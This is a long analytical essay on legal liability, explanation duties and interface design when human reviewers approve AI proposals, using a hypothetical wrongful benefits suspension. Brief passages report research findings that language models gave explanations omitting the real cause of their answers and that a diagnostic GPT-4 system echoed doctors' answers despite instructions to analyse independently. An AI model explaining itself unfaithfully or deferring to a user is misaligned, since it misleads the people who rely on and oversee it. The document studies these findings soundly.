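Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answer to Moffatt. If an employee had approved it first, the airline would have been no less responsible for the information on its website, and it could also have been vicariously liable for the employee's carelessness. The benefits agency therefore can't defend itself by claiming that the system made the decision.

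### How far the developer is liable in the UK

The agency and the developer will usually have a contract that determines who bears which losses. The claimant isn't a party to it, so her main way to recover from the developer is to sue in negligence.

A developer that builds a system for one narrow task is more exposed to liability than one that supplies a general-purpose model. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the UKJT's example of software for reading scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the software probably had errors, that radiologists would probably struggle to detect them and that they would probably cause harm. A developer therefore can't assume that human review protects it from liability, and the claim against it is stronger if it knows that reviewers will miss a certain kind of error.

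English negligence law rarely compensates people for losing money unless they also suffer an injury or damage to their property. The claimant would therefore struggle to recover the missed payments from a developer that had never dealt with her. Her depression is a recognised illness, so she has a better chance of compensation for that, although courts also limit claims for psychiatric harm.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it probably doesn't cover software on its own. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts a smart fridge, which may be covered, with a stand-alone AI system, which is unlikely to be. A patient harmed by faulty AI might therefore have a claim without proving carelessness if the AI was built into a scanner, but not if the hospital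 used it through a website. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software.

### The EU's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after" that date, but a correction moved the start one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

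Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes two rules that help claimants when only the developer knows how a system works. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

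The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If the claimant lived in the EU, she might recover damages for her depression but not for eight weeks of missed payments. She would also have to show that the system lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test better suited to a tool that misses tumours than to one that wrongly suspends benefits.

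A reviewer's carelessness wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to the injured person. Under Article 13 of the directive, the developer must pay in full even if someone else's act contributed to the harm, and can then try to recover a share from that person. The agency could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it on the agency's records.

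Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The table combines Reed Smith's survey from late summer with later information from Wolf Theiss and national sources.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Passed by the Bundestag in October | Germany |
| Backed by a parliamentary committee in November, with a proposed start on 1 January 2027 | Sweden |
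| Draft published but not adopted by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| First steps taken by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports the German vote, and Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the Swedish dates. The delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. In a state that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament passes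 it late.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness had led to harm from AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules again in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough.

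Bringing back the 2022 text would do little to help people harmed by reviewed proposals. Its preamble excluded cases where a person made the decision and the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act in the usual way. Investigators can often trace who clicked "approve", but proving that better review would have prevented the harm is much harder.

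### Would a careful reviewer have caught the error?

To win damages for the agency's understaffing, the claimant must prove that a reviewer with enough time would probably have refused the suspension. Suppose hurried reviewers catch 40% of wrong proposals and unhurried ones catch 60%, including all those that hurried reviewers would catch. Of 50 wrong proposals a week, hurried reviewers miss 30 and unhurried ones would miss 20, so the understaffing harms ten people a week.

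But nobody knows which ten of the 30 proper review would have helped. Each person can show only a one in three chance of being among them, and a civil court requires more than 50%. Without other evidence, all 30 lose, even though the agency's carelessness harmed ten of them. Statistics alone could support a claim only if the unhurried reviewers caught more than 70% of wrong proposals. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused to award damages for the lost chance.

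Evidence about the claimant's own file could change the result. If the payslip was on the first page and plainly contradicted the tax record, a careful reviewer would almost certainly have noticed. If the agency's software never displayed it, even an unlimited amount of time wouldn't have helped. The best records would show:

- which documents were available, and which ones the reviewer opened;
- what the screen displayed, including the score and the version of the system;
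- how long the reviewer spent on the file, and how many others he had to finish that day; and
- what reviewers did with other files containing the same error.

Missing evidence may not protect an agency that recorded only the time of approval, because English courts can treat the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) for this principle and notes that the UKJT would apply it to a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an AI output was reliable, but didn't.

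Experts could also run the system again with the correct salary to see whether it still proposed a suspension. They could test the review similarly, by giving other reviewers enough time and a batch of files that included the claimant's. If eight out of ten refused the suspension, she would have much better evidence than an average catch rate.

Under this test, the agency is better off if no reviewer could have found the error, but that makes it easier to argue that the developer should have warned people about it. The developer would therefore prefer to show that any careful reviewer would have found it.

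Even then, the reviewer's mistake might not release the developer from liability. The UKJT cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a patient's breast implant ruptured. The manufacturer had failed to warn her surgeon properly about this risk, and argued that he might not have passed the warning on. The Supreme Court of Canada held that she didn't have to prove he would have passed it on. An English court could take a similar view of a developer that hid a known weakness from the agency and then claimed that the reviewers would have ignored it.

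Courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation. When several careless parties contribute to a single harm, a claimant may need to prove only that each made a material contribution. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from this rule. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords went further for workers with a cancer caused by asbestos. Scientists could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so the workers had to prove only that each employer had materially increased the risk. A similar rule would help all 30 benefits claimants, but A&O Shearman notes that courts haven't applied the *Fairchild* rule outside personal injury. It would also make the agency pay 20 people whom better review wouldn't have protected.

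### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

The claimant may be able to recover damages from the agency even if the public, the press or a disciplinary panel blames the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She calls this kind of misplaced blame a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

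One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made errors, but the airline industry had also decided to leave them the task of flying by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practice.

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving,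 and had programmed that system to delay emergency braking for one second. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, done too little to prevent complacency, and rarely checked recordings of its drivers' behaviour.

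Only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family when a prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

### Does personal responsibility make reviewers careful?

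The opposing view is that protecting people like Vasquez from blame would make accidents more likely, because a reviewer who knows that someone else will always answer for mistakes has less reason to look for them. Uber's managers couldn't watch the road for Vasquez, and the benefits agency can give its reviewers more time but can't make them use it to read the file.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias than students who didn't. But having to explain one's work to a researcher is much milder than the threat of prosecution, and the students had a real chance to check the aid.

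McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests that if an agency investigated only its reviewers' overrides, they would defer to the AI more rather than take more care. The agency would do better to examine some approvals too, and to ask whether the reviewer made a reasonable check, not only whether the outcome was bad.

On a common philosophical view that goes back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame only if they knew or should have known what they were doing and had enough control to do otherwise. By this standard, Vasquez deserved some blame. She knew that her job was to watch the road, and she could have put the phone down. Uber, unlike Vasquez, could have redesigned the software or brought back the second crew member, and it had good reason to know that people lose concentration when they watch a system that seldom needs them. Her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame isn't a fixed amount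 to be divided between them.

The reviewer in the benefits case deserves blame if he had half an hour, knew that tax records were sometimes wrong and didn't open the payslip. He deserves little or none if he had one minute and a target he couldn't meet if he read the files. The agency that set the target may also investigate him, which would give it an interest in finding that he should have been more careful.

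## What reasons are owed to the person affected?

The claimant who lost her flat because a stranger's salary was attributed to her needed an explanation long before her case required a lawyer. If the agency's first letter had named the company supposedly paying her, she could have phoned that day to say she had never worked there.

When she asks why her payments stopped, the agency could explain three different things:

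- **How the system works in general.** It compares claimants' records with past cases and proposes a suspension when the probability of ineligibility reaches 70%.
- **Why it proposed this action in this case.** The tax office's record showed wages far above the income she had reported.
- **Why the reviewer accepted the proposal.** He compared the record with her file and believed the record, or he was clearing a queue and clicked "approve".

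An agency can explain one of these fully without explaining the others. A web page about the model won't cover the salary, and a letter about the salary won't show whether the reviewer saw her payslip. The reviewer's reason may even differ from the system's. Suppose he distrusts the tax records but suspends the payments because she ignored two requests for information. An accurate explanation of the system's proposal would lead her to dispute the salary, when she needed to answer the requests.

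### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a general description of the system was enough. The leading ruling is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This score did not match the assessment behind the refusal. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months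 before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. It couldn't refuse to explain the calculation on the grounds that it was complicated. It also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

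Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU rejected that general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This process can be slow. CK won a court decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

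This right wouldn't help a benefits claimant if a reviewer had really made the decision, but Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers that situation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Those elements should include any reasons the reviewer had.

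It is less clear when anyone can use Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the July amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only particular duties. The amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union does not list Article 86 among them, so the article formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. A deployer can argue that no Annex III system is high-risk until then. A claimant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems well enough, but the deployer's argument seems stronger because the classification rules give the list its legal effect.

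Public authorities have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if the system they use is in use before the high-risk rules start and its design doesn't change significantly.

### The UK safeguards

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance, explains how organisations should apply the four safeguards that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires for solely automated decisions:

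- **Information.** The organisation must explain the actual decision, and can't just repeat its privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found.
- **Representations.** The person must have a chance to give their view and supply anything the organisation missed.
- **Human intervention.** On request, someone with the authority to change the decision must review it. That reviewer should have the original data as well as any new evidence. Spot checks don't count, because the person affected doesn't start them.
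- **Contest.** There must be a clear way to challenge the decision.

The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the case is complex. That is tolerable for a rejected job applicant, but a benefits claimant could miss a rent payment before anyone answers. The ICO also says organisations should use systems that leave an audit trail of the main decision points, and should record how the human reviewed the decision.

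The new rules don't cover decisions made before 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox (2026) in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents until that date for its planned statutory code. Mondaq (2026) summarises the ICO's findings from more than 30 employers, which include poor information for candidates and inconsistent safeguards.

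As an exception, the police can withhold all four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect gets this reconsideration instead of an explanation, and may never know about either decision.

A job candidate may want an explanation just as much when a manager makes the decision, but none of these safeguards then applies.

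### Refusals of credit in the United States

American lending law entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons in an *adverse-action notice*, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and CFPB (2023), a circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, applies this requirement to AI models.

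The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons given to an applicant to match the stage at which the application was refused. If it failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors that the system scored. If it passed and a loan officer then refused it, they must come from what the officer reviewed. For example, if an officer refuses a loan because a payslip looks altered, the lender can't instead cite the weakest factor in the credit score, such as a short credit history.

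The notices can still give little detail. Skadden (2024) quotes the commentary's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help applicants, and a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating how long would have been enough.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2022 circular that said lenders could not excuse themselves because their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The National Consumer Law Center points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change, so lenders still owe accurate reasons (NCLC, 2025). But the CFPB also said it was reducing enforcement, which leaves more to private lawsuits and other authorities. The withdrawal may not be permanent, according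 to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes. None concerns adverse-action notices, but one makes them less useful. The CFPB had described the notices as a way to identify discrimination, but the regulation no longer recognises *disparate impact*, discrimination through a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant might still learn from a notice that a neutral factor led to the refusal, but under the amended rule, the factor's unequal effect on people of her race would not be enough for a claim. A court could, however, disagree with the CFPB about what the Act covers.

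### When public bodies must give reasons

Many English statutes require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and judges add a duty where fairness demands it, but the law does not require reasons for every decision. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners his reasons if he set a longer minimum term than the judges had recommended. Reasons can be short, but under *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) they must let the reader understand why the decision-maker decided as they did on the main points in dispute. A Universal Credit claimant whose decision notice contains no reasons has a month to ask for them in writing.

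The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give people notice, reasons and a chance to be heard before it cuts off their welfare payments. These requirements also apply when software calculates the benefits. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled people, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked cuts until the state sent people proper notices.

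| Duty | Applies to | How the system works | Why it made this proposal | Why the person accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions | In outline | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role | Probably, if it was a main element | Probably, as a main element |
| UK, Article 22C | Significant, solely automated decisions | In outline | Yes | No, though the person can ask for a human review |
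| Regulation B | Refusals of credit | No | Main factors, if scoring led to the refusal | Main factors, if an officer refused |
| English public law | Decisions where statute or fairness requires reasons | Rarely | If the decision rests on it | Yes |

### A secret score at sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016) was an early test of how much a person can learn about a score that counts against them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores but not how the tool had weighed the facts, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

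The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the tool, which came from public records and his own answers. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score is based on groups rather than the individual, and that some studies have found such tools may rate minority offenders too high.

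Loomis therefore got the facts in his case and some general cautions about the tool, but no explanation of how those facts had produced his score. He could correct a wrong conviction date, for example, but couldn't tell whether the correction would matter. A judge can also easily appear to meet the requirement for independent reasons. The judge in his case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could test that.

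The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, but some later decisions have given people more access. Also in 2017, the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* that a man had a right to see his full assessment from a different tool because a judge had used it to set his probation conditions. A 2019 Idaho law stops makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in criminal cases. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a lawsuit about parole in New York, a federal judge ordered the maker of COMPAS to give data to the prisoners' expert under confidentiality rules. This is close to the CJEU's solution, since someone outside the company can examine the method without publishing it. But Wisconsin's ruling still stands, and a defendant's access depends largely on the state.

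### One suspension, two letters

Imagine that the benefits agency stops payments to anyone who earns more than £1,900 a month. Its system has found a 99% probability that the claimant is ineligible, and a reviewer has accepted the proposal. The agency could send her this:

> We have assessed your claim using our eligibility system. The system found a 99% probability that you no longer qualify. An officer has confirmed this result and suspended your payments from 1 March. If you disagree, please contact us.

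Or it could send her this:

> I have suspended your payments from 1 March because the tax office's records show that Kestrel Freight paid you £2,900 in February. You also reported £640 from Hill Street Nursery, which brings the total to £3,540, above the limit of £1,900. Our computer system compared these records and proposed the suspension. I then read your file. Your payslip from Hill Street Nursery confirms the £640, but it can't show whether you have a second job. You had not replied to our question about Kestrel Freight, so I relied on the tax record. If Kestrel Freight did not pay you, your earnings were below the limit and I would restart your payments. You can ask for a review by calling the number above, writing to us or using your online account, and you don't need to send a document. A different officer will carry out the review. If you still disagree, you can appeal to an independent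 tribunal.

After the first letter, she might send her tenancy agreement, her bank statements or nothing, because she doesn't know what she has to disprove. The second letter names a company she has never worked for. It leaves out the 99% figure, which she couldn't use and which might persuade her that objecting was pointless.

Before it sends the letter, the agency needs to check that it can keep the promise to restart her payments. The model may use hundreds of facts, and without the wages its score might fall only from 99% to 75%, which is still above the 70% cut-off. The system would then propose another suspension next month even though she had done what the letter asked. Someone should run the case again without the wages, and the reviewer should decide what to do if the system still proposes a suspension.

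Agencies that look for fraud have a reason to be less open, because a detailed letter can show dishonest claimants what to hide. This is a weak reason to withhold the name of an employer, since claimants already know that the agency checks earnings. It is a stronger reason if the system flagged ten claims because they came from the same phone. The agency could then describe the concern in general terms and show the details to a tribunal. An honest claimant who had borrowed a neighbour's phone would find a general description harder to answer, so the tribunal would have to examine the details carefully.

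### Reasons invented afterwards

If each of the longer letters took ten minutes to write, the letters for 1,000 suspensions a week would take about 167 of the 175 hours that the agency's five reviewers work between them. The agency might be tempted to approve the proposals first and have an AI system write the letters from the files.

The reviewer spent less than a minute on the claimant's case and never read the payslip, so he could not honestly have written the second letter. But he or an AI system could write the same letter afterwards, and she would have no way to tell. She might then spend weeks answering an argument that played no part in the decision.

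People can invent reasons without meaning to deceive. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the face they had rejected had. A choice between faces matters much less than stopping someone's income, so reviewers may remember their decisions better. But a reviewer who has approved 200 files in a day probably can't remember why he approved a particular one.

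An AI system that drafts the letter has even less to go on. It can read the file, but it has no record of the reviewer's reasons unless he wrote them down. If the agency asks it to explain why the payments stopped, it will look for facts that support stopping them. Even its explanations of its own answers may be unreliable. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but a better model would still lack the reviewer's reasons if they were never in the file.

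There is a case for accepting reasons written after the decision, provided the reviewer is prepared to change the decision if the reasons don't hold up. A judge may sense the right answer before working out the argument for it, and writing the argument down can expose a mistake. On this view, the claimant should care whether the stated facts are true and justify the suspension, not what went through the reviewer's head. But if the reviewer isn't prepared to change the decision, the claimant can prove that Kestrel Freight never paid her and still receive a second letter with a new reason.

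English courts usually let a public body clarify its reasons after a decision, but rarely let it substitute different ones. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council refused to house a family, saying it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them in Greece. When the family challenged the decision, an officer said that he had assumed the harassment was real and had refused for another reason. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its stated reason. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts similarly judge a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

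These rules help when a public body changes its reasons. They are much less useful when the reasons in its first letter were invented, because there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Lending law deals with that problem more directly. Compliance Alliance quotes Regulation B, which says a lender breaks the rule if the reasons it ticks on a form "are not the factors actually used". The applicant still has to find out which factors the lender used.

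If nobody read the file, the agency should tell the claimant that the decision was automated and offer her the safeguards for automated decisions. The letter would be less reassuring, but she would know that if she asked for a human review, it could be the first her case had received.

### What a record can prove

A record made when the reviewer decides is much better evidence of his reason than a letter written a month later. A reliable time stamp shows that he didn't make up the reason in response to her complaint. The record can also prove a letter false, for example if the agency's letter describes a comparison with her payslip but the log shows that nobody opened the payslip.

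The log can't prove that the reviewer approved the proposal for the reason given. He may have opened a payslip without reading it. A note that he typed before clicking "approve" shows that he had thought of the reason by then, but he may already have decided to accept the proposal and then looked for something to write.

Identical wording is another ambiguous clue. If 300 letters contain the same paragraph about unanswered messages, the agency may have pasted it without checking. But one payroll error could also have affected 300 people in the same way, and then the same explanation would be right for all of them. Someone would have to open a few of the files to find out which happened.

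When AI drafts the reasons, the agency should keep the original draft, the reviewer's changes and the time of each. Suppose the draft appeared after the reviewer had approved the suspension, and he accepted all 180 words four seconds later. The claimant would then have strong evidence that the letter does not contain his reasons. If he had instead deleted a sentence about her payslip because he hadn't read the payslip, that would be good evidence that he had at least read the draft.

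## What should the reviewer see, and in what order?

The reviewer who stopped a claimant's payments because of a stranger's salary had opened a file that showed the proposal, "suspend payment", above the claimant's payslip. The agency could have arranged the same file in four main ways.

| What the reviewer sees | Independence | Speed | Acceptance by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal first | Low, because the reviewer reads the file with an answer in mind | Fast | Usually popular |
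| The file first, and the proposal only after a provisional decision | Higher, but reviewers may also ignore good advice | The same or slightly slower | People find the advice less useful |
| Evidence for and against, with no proposal | High | Slowest | Little tested |
| The file, with the proposal behind a button | Depends on how soon the reviewer clicks | Probably slower | People find it more complicated |

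### Deciding before seeing the proposal

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, made suggestions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

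| | Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Made the best replacement, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 17% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 35% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 33% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. It didn't improve results overall because people also followed correct advice less often, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the advice over having them click a button to see it.

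Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked them slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference in liking was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also benefited most from the designs. Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

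Professionals may behave differently, because they have their own habits and more to lose. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the image, and eight had to record a provisional answer first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its findings from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings, and the order hardly mattered for critical ones, such as those that could kill the dog.

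On the findings with the clearest right answers, radiologists who saw the AI's view at once were correct 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who decided before seeing its view were correct 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. Deciding first therefore reduced errors when the AI was wrong but added some when it was right. Either order took about two and a half minutes per image.

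The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also rated its advice as less useful. If an agency asks reviewers for a provisional decision, they may defend that decision.

Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to revise their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before consulting the AI and 85% if they used it from the start. The two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Among doctors who answered first, the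 AI's input improved these two parts in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A likely reason they revised more than the radiologists is that the system set out where its assessment differed from the doctor's and criticised both, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores.

The trial also exposed a weakness in asking the AI second. Doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its answers followed theirs, and a doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had been given them and 3% of cases where it hadn't.

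In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who score sleep recordings counted brief disturbances in a patient's sleep, with AI help either from the start or as a check on their finished work. On the main measure of counting accuracy, the gain was roughly four times as large when the help came as a check. Most scorers still preferred to have it from the start, because it made the work quicker and made them more confident.

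Having reviewers decide before they see the system's proposal makes most sense when they have a fair chance of catching what the system missed, or when wrongly accepting a proposal does much more harm than wrongly refusing one. Both are true of a proposed benefits suspension that a reviewer can check against a payslip. If the system is much better than the reviewer and both have the same information, deciding first may lead the reviewer to reject good advice more often than it helps them catch errors.

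### Evidence without a proposal

Most decision software gives an answer and then justifies it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this "recommend and defend" approach with *evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the person. In the claimant's file, the tax office's record of wages from Kestrel Freight would be evidence for suspension, while her payslip from another employer and the lack of any earlier payment from Kestrel Freight would be evidence against it.

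Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 members of the public sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group, and so was people's ability to tell real themes from false ones.

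Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than those who worked without AI. This shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation, and it remained when people could also explore other interpretations. Participants who saw only the evidence needed about as much of it as those without AI. Knowing more about such puzzles made participants more accurate but didn't prevent the shift.

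The benefits reviewers catch 60% of wrong suspensions and refuse 2% of right ones. If a recommendation with an explanation made them more willing to accept a suspension by as much as in the experiment (about a third of a standard deviation), they would catch about 46% of wrong suspensions and refuse fewer than 1% of right ones.

| | Wrongful suspensions missed | Right suspensions refused | Total mistakes | Weighted harm |
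|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard | 20 | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| Lower standard | 27 | 8 | 35 | 116 |

An agency that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement, even though seven more people a week would lose money they were owed. This is only an illustration, because benefits staff may not shift as far as people solving word puzzles.

Working from evidence alone was also slower, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 with a simple recommendation. If benefits files took longer in the same proportion, the agency would need eight or nine reviewers instead of five. It might reserve this design for suspensions that could cause someone to lose their home.

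### When does an explanation help?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI system says only that there is a way through, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow it and see at once whether it crosses a wall.

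They sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together always did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the combination did better, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

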